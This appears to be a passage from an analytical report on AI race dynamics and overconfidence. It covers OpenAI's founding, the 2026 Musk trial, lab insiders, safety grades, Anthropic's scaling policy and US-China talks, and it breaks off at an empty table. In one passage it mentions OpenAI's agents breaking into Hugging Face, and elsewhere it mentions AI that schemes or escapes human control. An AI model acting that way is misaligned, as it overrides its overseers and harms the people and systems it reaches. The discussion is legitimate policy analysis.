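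The people in this dispute disagreed about who would use AI well. Nobody claimed to be better at alignment, which would have been easier to settle with evidence. But the emails include one overconfident technical forecast. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would "completely solve the problem of adversarial examples by the end of August". Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make an AI system misread them. Nine years later, Anthropic was still warning that it could not guarantee its safeguards against attackers who keep adapting. Developers rarely make predictions about safety that are precise enough to check, and this one was badly wrong, though one missed deadline in an upbeat message to a funder does not show that OpenAI's judgement was generally poor.

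### What the 2026 trial added

Musk sued OpenAI, accusing Altman of breaking a promise to keep it a nonprofit, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, report that both men said they had wanted to build AGI for everyone's benefit and keep it out of any one person's control. Each side accused the other of wanting that control. Musk testified that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk also told the jury that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist".

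Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, gave the clearest testimony about racing. He described a February 2018 staff meeting of 50 to 60 people at which Musk announced that Tesla would compete with OpenAI for engineers. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Achiam thought Musk was determined to pursue AGI aggressively because another company might get there first and misuse it. Achiam told Musk that a race was an "unsafe proposition", since nobody knew enough about AGI to build it safely in a hurry. Musk called him a "jackass", Piedmont Exedra reports, and Achiam's colleagues later gave him a small trophy of a golden donkey for standing up to Musk. Achiam was recalling a conversation from eight years earlier, and he worked for the company Musk was suing. But if his memory is right, Musk used his distrust of a rival as a reason to hurry, and at least one employee immediately warned him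 that hurrying was unsafe.

The trial also weakened both sides' claims to be the responsible one. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had accepted a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The judge pointed out that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described. OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, testified that Altman had told her the GPT-4 Turbo model did not need a review by the company's deployment safety board, Big Technology reports. On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours of deliberation. It did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the verdict did not settle which side had been more responsible.

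### Leaving to do it better

Dario Amodei, who led the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* argued that the company had to build powerful models itself because much safety research is possible only on models at or near the frontier. A careful lab that stays far behind, it argued, cannot do the most important work. Anthropic acknowledged that this research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also wrote that if alignment proved impossible, its job would be to find the evidence and sound the alarm.

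OpenAI dates the start of xAI to March 2023, the same month Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In a television interview in April, he accused OpenAI of training its AI to lie and said he would build one that sought the truth above all. He reasoned that such an AI would be unlikely to destroy humanity because it would find people an interesting part of the universe. This is a claim about alignment as well as good use, though Musk offered it as a hope and cited no experiment.

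Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to build only a safe superintelligence and to shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. In its founding announcement, the company also said it would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Each of these new companies offered an alternative to developers its founders distrusted, but also added a competitor to the race. In most of the race models described earlier, an additional competitor makes a disaster more likely unless it is safer than the others by enough to compensate.

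### What insiders said in 2026

Jacob Coxon described Anthropic's reasoning more fully than the company has. According to his account in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), staff think that no rival will act as responsibly as they will, and that Anthropic therefore has the best chance of working out how to build superintelligence safely. This conclusion does not follow, because a slightly less responsible rival could have a better chance if it had more money, better researchers or a longer lead.

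Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood them and raced anyway. He also gave up money to speak freely. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. This makes a profit motive less likely, but it does not make him a reliable judge of what thousands of colleagues believe.

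He also gave Time a somewhat different explanation, describing colleagues who were resigned to the race and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could. Someone in that position may not think her employer is the best, only that quitting would change nothing. Both beliefs keep people at work, but evidence that a rival is equally careful would weaken only the belief that one's employer is the best.

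Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, publicly supported parts of Coxon's account. Speaking for himself, he wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that senior employees tend to be more worried about extinction than junior ones. If so, people can be aware of the risks and still believe that Anthropic is the right company to build AI.

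Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluation organisation METR shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he describes safety researchers who feel trapped because "less conscientious people take their place" if they stop, but they may contribute to enormous harm if they continue. He does not think Anthropic's record justifies much confidence. The company had not had an incident as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but he thought that was "partly a matter of luck". Two equally careful companies can easily have different records over a short period, as Benoît and Dubra's drivers did.

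The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, described this belief as industry-wide in his October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He wrote that each American AI company thinks it must beat the others and claims that only it would deploy AI morally. He rejected these claims and argued that neither the United States nor China, nor any company, was prepared to build AI safely. He also admitted that he had once dismissed his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm.

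Yet Bengio is highly confident in his own project, LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded to build AI that follows human safety instructions and does not scheme against people. Shortly after Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it, he wrote that he had "never been more confident" of being on a path to controllable AI, and he asked company researchers to join such efforts. His confidence may have good grounds. LawZero has no shareholders, and he asks for more time rather than permission to move faster. But he has an obvious interest in believing in the project, and outsiders have as much reason to ask for his evidence as for anyone else's.

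### Better than the rest, but not good enough

Anthropic expects to be ahead of other companies on safety but is unsure it will succeed. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it writes that it would "broadly expect to lead the industry" in reducing risk from AI that can automate research, but that it cannot guarantee on its own how safe such AI would be. Evan Hubinger likewise said that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it was "not clearly on track" to have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

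Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade is also hard to reconcile with simple overconfidence. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance that people would lose control of advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or something similarly severe. That question had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger was more pessimistic than the typical respondent. He may still be too optimistic, but he is not denying the danger to justify his job.

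Jakub Pachocki, who said that no lab had solved alignment well enough, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd", according to Axios. But he also argued that more powerful AI will be needed to make later AI safe. If he is right, a developer that doubts its present methods has a reason to keep building, because the next model may provide what they lack. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter asking for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development.

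A developer that doubts its own ability to build beneficial AI still has a reason to race if it doubts its rival's ability more, unless the developers can agree to wait.

### How outsiders rate the companies

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies. The experts graded them on 37 indicators in six areas, including existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival.

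| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

These grades support Anthropic's view that it is more careful than its competitors as a group, but they give less support to a belief that it is much safer than OpenAI. The two companies have the same grade for existential safety, and OpenAI scored higher for assessing risks. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI finished first, the world would lose only the difference in safety between the two. The loss might be much larger if DeepSeek or xAI were likely to finish first instead.

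Musk sees himself as a guardian of AI safety, but xAI ranked seventh on safety. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

The index is a limited measure of who would build beneficial AI. The experts relied mostly on public information, so a company that publishes more can earn a better grade without being as far ahead in practice. They collected no evidence after 3 June, so the grades don't account for the summer's incidents. The grades are also not probabilities, so nobody can convert a difference of 0.38 points into a difference in the chance of catastrophe. One of the seven experts, Stuart Russell, was also a paid witness for Musk in the OpenAI trial, but Musk's company xAI received a failing grade, so there is no sign that this helped it.

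A survey of employees would provide more direct evidence of how AI companies see themselves. Researchers could ask staff at every lab how likely each company is to build beneficial AI, then compare each company's rating from its own staff with its rating from staff at the other labs. The index doesn't measure this, because its survey asked companies about their practices. Only five of the nine companies completed it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Statements from employees who resign or speak publicly cannot show how common a belief is among those who say nothing.

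### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. This was the policy's main commitment, and it did not depend on what rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the commitment, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

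The current policy makes three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that case, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it does.
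- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying.

"Highly capable" here means able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically.

These promises do not cover the situation that most resembles a race, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that situation Anthropic would consider pausing but does not promise to. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in, and expects to often lack the information to be sure. A company that underrates its rivals' precautions will wrongly conclude that the second promise does not apply. If it also overrates their speed, it will think it has no lead to use for safety work.

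The policy contains some checks on this judgement. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers would impose the risk anyway, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements force the company to state its reasoning, but people inside Anthropic still write the comparison with other developers.

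The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticises Anthropic for dropping a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. It also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake. A promise that a company would break under pressure may do more harm than an honest statement that it might not pause. But people who trusted the old promise have less reason to rely on the new one.

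### The race to the top

In the companies' best argument, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", a careful company at the frontier adopts a good practice, customers and employees come to expect it, and rivals copy it. This does not require any company to be uniquely virtuous. Amodei told Fridman that the approach was "not about being the good guy" but about making it possible for every company to be one. A developer that fell far behind would lose much of this influence, because fewer people would care how it tested its models.

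There is some evidence that a company can influence others by example. METR counted twelve developers that had published safety policies, and GovAI writes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic's example may not be the only reason companies published these policies, since they were also preparing for those laws. Rivals also don't always copy the stricter practice. In 2025, OpenAI added a provision that lets it adjust its requirements in response to a less careful rival, and Anthropic itself retreated from stricter practice the following year.

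Whether a careful company does more good than harm depends on how much it speeds up the race. Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of building beneficial AI if they are cautious. A third enters with a 60% chance, and all three are equally likely to win. The added competition makes everyone hurry, which lowers each developer's chance by 6 percentage points. The overall chance of a good outcome falls from 50% to about 47%, even though the newcomer really is the safest.

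The newcomer's entry would be worthwhile only if its example raised each rival's chance by more than 4 points. If the newcomer wrongly believed its own chance was 80%, it would expect its entry to raise the overall chance to 54% even if it influenced nobody. It would then have less reason to check whether rivals were following its example. The figures are invented, but they show that the argument for a race to the top needs evidence of how rivals respond, as well as evidence that the careful company is careful.

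### Error, justified belief or useful rhetoric

In private emails, OpenAI's founders expressed the same distrust of Google and the same confidence in their own motives that Musk later described in court. This suggests that their claims of responsibility were not only public relations. They also knew that these claims were useful for recruiting. A few days before the launch, Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

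The gap between what companies say and what they do is better evidence of rhetoric. The New York politician Alex Bores accused technology companies of asking for caution while paying lobbyists to oppose it, and cited OpenAI's efforts in several states to oppose mandatory outside audits. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. The labs also have a lot to gain from a good reputation. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

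AI companies' warnings about extinction look more sincere than their claims to be the responsible one. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) quotes Vishal Maini, a former Google DeepMind employee, who said that when he joined, nobody at the company had permission to discuss human extinction publicly. A company that saw such warnings as good marketing would be unlikely to ban them. But a sincere fear of AI does not prove that a company is sincere, or correct, when it claims to be more responsible than its rivals. Herbst thinks the heads of the labs race because each distrusts the others and considers himself "the safe pair of hands".

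Anthropic, which outside experts rank first, has the strongest case for believing it is the responsible one, and xAI has the weakest. Even for Anthropic, the evidence supports only the modest claim that it is more careful than most of its competitors, not that its advantage over OpenAI is large enough to justify the extra danger of racing. Employees who believe the advantage is larger may be sincerely mistaken, or may have seen internal evidence that outsiders have not.

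Rhetoric can also become sincere belief as a company grows. If its founders exaggerate their sense of responsibility in order to recruit, the people who join will tend to be those who believed the claim. Those employees can then repeat it sincerely, and leaders who trust them may take their agreement as independent confirmation.

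## What governments believe about their own AI and their rivals'

Governments often explain why they should lead in AI, but they rarely say how likely they think they are to keep it under control. American officials mostly argue that China would misuse the technology, and Chinese officials mostly argue that China would share it fairly. Neither government has published an estimate of its chance of building beneficial AI, so the evidence about their confidence comes from official statements, surveys, experiments and earlier arms races.

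### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the argument in his June 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. An authoritarian government with that advantage could watch and suppress its own people so thoroughly that nobody could ever remove it, and could impose the same system abroad. Democratic governments also abuse power, but elections, courts and a free press give people some means of stopping the abuse.

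Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead would make AI safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his argument that a healthy lead gives a country "room to maneuver", because it can use part of the lead to work on alignment. With a two-year lead, but not a two-month one, a country can stop for a year and still finish first. The United States could then use its strong position to negotiate international safety rules.

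Dario Amodei proposed a similar plan, which he called an "entente strategy", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, restrict its rivals' access to them and develop AI quickly. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei did not think AI would automatically favour democracy, and saw this as a reason for democracies to act.

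In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the case for racing to four assumptions:

- it is technically feasible to build AGI soon;
- a country that controls AGI while its competitors do not can dominate them;
- a country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that power;
- some other country is racing, or probably will.

None of these assumptions requires Americans to be better at alignment than anyone else. But the second applies only to a country that controls its AGI. If the winner loses control of its system, how well it would have used that system does not matter.

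The US government has adopted much of this argument. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". A commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In September 2026 President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called American labs' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

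These statements express confidence about speed and distrust of China, but contain almost nothing about whether American AI would stay under control. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, which suggests he thinks the danger is small whoever builds it. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he told reporters in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Trump treated safety measures as a threat to the American lead, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to give up some of that lead to improve safety.

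### A better political system does not keep AI under control

A government can be right about its rival's politics and still be wrong to race. Suppose a democracy has a 90% chance of using a safe AI well and its rival has a 30% chance. If each has a 50% chance of keeping its AI under control, a democratic victory has a 45% chance of turning out well and a rival victory has a 15% chance, a gap of 30 percentage points. If each has only a 10% chance of keeping control, those figures fall to 9% and 3%, a gap of 6 points.

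The two countries can now face the same choice as the two developers in the earlier example, with the same odds of finishing first. Racing again costs 6 points, here taken off a country's chance of keeping control. If s is the chance of keeping control without racing, the democracy's gain from racing is

0.15s − 0.675 × 0.06 if the rival is cautious,

0.15s − 0.375 × 0.06 if the rival races.

Whatever its rival does, the democracy should therefore race if s is above 27% and stay cautious if s is below 15%. Between those values, it should do what its rival does. A government that puts s at 50% will race. If s is really 10%, racing is a mistake, even though the government judged its rival's politics correctly and claimed no special skill at alignment.

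Overrating both sides equally widens the gap here, because a country's good intentions count only if its AI does what the country wants. In the example of the two developers, it did no harm because the gap stayed the same. The calculation also treats a loss of control as no worse than misuse by the rival. Someone who thinks human extinction would be worse than tyranny should want a higher chance of control before racing.

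The 0.9 figure for good use also needs evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator inside the United States. A preference for democracy is a reason to trust institutions that limit power, but superintelligence might let whoever controls it escape those limits.

### What Chinese officials claim

China announced its best-known statement on the subject, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023. The government called for AI that serves people and always remains under human control. It also said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress. The last point implicitly criticised American restrictions on chip exports. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed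 a global organisation for AI cooperation, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

President Xi Jinping also called on China and the United States to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong, 2026).

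Like the American statements, the Chinese ones are mainly claims that the government would use AI well. China presents itself as the country that would share AI, and the United States as the one that would keep it from dictators. Both say that people should stay in control of AI, but they disagree about which people. Each may sincerely believe that the world would be worse off if its rival won.

Chinese officials wrote these texts partly to win support from other governments, especially in developing countries, so the texts are weak evidence of what the leadership privately believes. They also do not cover whether China would be better than the United States at aligning a superintelligent system.

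### Whom the public trusts

The best international data on public trust come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the EU, the US and China to regulate AI effectively. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, as well as a separate American sample, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Each median in the table is the middle country's figure. The results for the EU, the US and China come from Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), and the median for people's own countries comes from *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025).

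| Regulator | Median: trust / do not trust | Americans: trust / do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% / 32% | 44% / 47% |
| European Union | 53% / 34% | 43% / 40% |
| United States | 37% / 48% | 44% / 47% |
| China | 27% / 60% | 13% / 76% |

People in most countries do not share the American view of who should lead. More of them trust the United States than China, but in a typical country more people distrust the United States than trust it. Americans trust the EU about as much as their own government. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trust China than distrust it.

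Trust in one's own country to regulate AI ranges from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in regulation, but political loyalty also matters. Poushter and colleagues found that in most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country's regulation. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Respondents seem to have judged a government's AI policy largely by whether they liked the government.

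Another survey gave a much lower figure for the United States. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, according to a summary of Stanford University's AI Index in dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*. It would therefore be wrong to describe the American public as confident in its government's ability to manage AI.

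Trust in regulation is only a proxy for the belief that drives a race. Someone may trust the EU to protect her privacy and have no opinion about whether it could control a superintelligent system. She could also trust several countries at once, because many countries could regulate AI well at the same time. Pew surveyed the public, but officials decide whether to race. It also did not survey people in China, so its figures cannot show whether Chinese people distrust the United States as much as Americans distrust China.

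### How well officials know what they know

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were attending four advanced military colleges, where the survey was part of the course, and more than 90% of most classes took part. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgements. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

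The officials were far too confident. Statements they considered 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Answering in words didn't help, since 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. They did worse on forecasts than on current facts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

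Friedman scored each answer by the square of its distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. A 90% estimate scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, while a 50% estimate always scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% of officials would have done better by answering "50%" to everything. The officials had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit to their scores. If they had been less certain every time, 96% of them would have scored better.

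In the study, Friedman randomly gave officials one of two opposite questions, such as whether the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, or the reverse. The average answers to each pair should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. Officials who are asked whether China is racing to superintelligence may therefore put the chance that it is racing higher than officials who are asked whether it is holding back.

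An error of that kind could change an official's decision about whether to race. In the earlier example with a gap of 12 points, each developer did best to copy its rival, and the benefit of copying was the same whether the rival raced or was cautious. For an official who is 90% sure that the rival is racing, racing has a clear advantage. If claims held with that much confidence are true only 57% of the time, the advantage is about a sixth as large, and a small additional reason for caution could outweigh it.

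However, Friedman measured overprecision and did not ask officials whether their own country was safer or more virtuous than its rivals. None of the officials came from China. They also answered quickly, while governments usually study important decisions for longer. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. But he also notes that groups can make their members' errors worse, particularly when the members already agree.

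Friedman reduced these errors by having some officials spend about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence before the test. These officials scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who had not done the reading (lower is better). They did better mostly because they became more cautious. He tested them only once, so the improvement may not last.

In 2006 Dominic Johnson, who later developed the model of overconfident competitors with Fowler, and several colleagues published an experiment that linked overconfidence about winning to aggression. About 200 volunteers played a wargame in which each led an imaginary country in a dispute with a neighbour over diamonds, and could negotiate, build up an army or attack. Before playing, they predicted how they would rank among all the players. On average they ranked themselves too high, and the most overconfident were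 more likely to attack.

The wargame tested overplacement, which Friedman's survey did not, but it tested volunteers instead of officials. It also found only a correlation between overconfidence and attacks, so something else, such as a taste for risk, might have caused both. The players were overconfident about winning, not about how well they would behave after a victory. Neither study directly shows that officials overrate their country's ability to build beneficial AI, but together they make it risky to assume that training and high stakes would prevent such a mistake.

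### The German bomb and the missile gap

Many of the scientists who urged the United States and Britain to build an atomic bomb were afraid that Germany would build one first. By the summer of 1942, German officials had concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept the work as a research project. In late 1944, the American intelligence mission Alsos found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around that time, but the project continued, and in August 1945 the United States used its bombs against Japan.

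The German physicists made the opposite mistake by assuming that they were ahead. When their British captors told them about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the Americans had built an atomic bomb. The physicists' confidence had not made them hurry, which fits the contest model described earlier, in which players who overrate their own speed relax against a weak rival.

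The American belief in a missile gap also began with an error about speed. In 1958 American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the country was falling behind. The United States learned in 1961 that it was well ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

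In both races, governments overestimated how fast a rival was moving, which is a different mistake from overestimating their own benevolence. The Allies were wrong about Hitler's progress toward a bomb but right to think he would put one to worse use than they would. Similarly, a government could overestimate how close China is to building superintelligence and still be right to fear what China would do with it.

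The two cases also show that correcting the mistake may not stop the race. By the time the evidence arrived, each programme had factories, budgets and supporters, and officials had found other reasons to continue. Information about a rival's AI programme would be more useful if it came before a government had built its plans around a race.

### Replies to racing

The usual case for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with these payoffs, in which the order matters more than the exact numbers:

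| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 4 | 2 |

Each country therefore races and gets 2 instead of 3.

Their first reply is that racing is much more dangerous than its supporters admit. A race could lead to a loss of control, to misuse of an AI that works as intended, or to war, if one country attacks another to stop it from finishing. It could also disrupt society faster than institutions can adapt, or lead people to hand more and more decisions to AI. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one danger still has to consider the others.

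Suppose these dangers reduce both countries' payoffs by 1.5 if either country races, since a catastrophe would also harm a country that holds back. Each country now does best by matching its rival. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3 and racing is worth only 2.5. If the rival races, racing is still better, because it is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth −1.5.

*The Manhattan Trap*, a 2024 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understood this, a country about to lose the race would have a strong reason to attack first, and the leading country would have a strong reason to neglect safety. If the leading country won, the few people in charge of its AI would have enough power to threaten its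 own democracy. Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma because both countries would prefer mutual restraint, and they think the two could cooperate if each could trust the other to hold back.

Overconfidence weakens this reply. If a government thinks that its own AI is unusually safe, it may believe that the harm to itself from racing alone would be only 0.5 instead of 1.5. Racing alone then seems worth 3.5, more than mutual restraint, and the government is back in a prisoner's dilemma. It could accept all the claims about the dangers of a race and still conclude that those dangers apply mainly to its rival.

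Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could completely dominate everyone else, and argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race. The second point can make holding back the better choice even with the original payoffs. Suppose the rival has a 90% chance of racing if the country races, but only a 20% chance if it holds back. Racing is then worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2, and holding back is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4. But if the rival has a 90% chance of racing whatever the country does, holding back is worth only 0.3, compared with 2.2 for racing. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on how much one country's choice affects the other's.

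### Whether China is racing

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall and colleagues, October 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. It notes that there is less secrecy and weaker control of technology than in the nuclear arms race, and that Chinese leaders do not publicly talk or act as if they were trying to get there first. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people connected with the United States created almost all of the story of such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that profit from it. Some of these people may be sincere, but China might start to race if the United States keeps insisting that China is already racing.

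Two of the paper's three authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation. The paper's evidence about China is also mostly public. A government racing in secret would try to produce the same public evidence, and American intelligence agencies may know more.

There is some evidence on the other side. In 2017 the Chinese government set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, publicly described a path to artificial superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite a news report from the following month that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. These facts show ambition, and Wu's speech shows that at least one large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but they do not show that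 the state has decided to sacrifice safety to get there first.

The American government has not always behaved as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip, under certain conditions. Their argument has since become weaker, because in mid-November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese customers can rent. AsiaOne reported Bessent as saying that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. If China is that far behind, the United States has more time for safety work than its talk of a close race implies.

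### The talks of 2026

The United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought the talks would serve US interests by revealing more about China's progress and weaknesses. In September, mutual distrust and accusations of AI theft were still hindering the talks, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

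When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange planned for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of AI. Bessent said that month that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue does not commit either country to slow down.

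After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had also agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. Such an agreement would go further than a 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's report of the meeting includes only Xi's general remark about human control, not an agreement on military decisions.

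The talks are evidence that both governments see some AI dangers as shared and that neither considers its rival wholly indifferent to safety. But they give no evidence that either would give up a lead. Bessent told CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs needed to stay ahead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

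## How mutual overconfidence affects agreement

Two developers who each believe they are the safer builder can still both want an agreement to slow down. In the earlier example, A and B both race, and each rates that outcome at 0.59, although each rates mutual caution at 0.65. If someone could enforce a slowdown on both, each would agree to it without conceding that the other is as safe.

Confidence about winning can change that. Suppose each developer thinks it has a 3/4 chance of being first in an all-out race, perhaps because it has more computing power or a strong model it has not released. Under a pact that holds both to the same pace, it expects only a 1/2 chance. Each now rates racing at

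3/4 × 0.74 + 1/4 × 0.44 = 0.665,

which is slightly better than the 0.65 it expects from the pact. The table compares this case with three others.

| Chance of a good outcome when cautious: own AI / rival's | Own chance of winning an all-out race | Value of the pact | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
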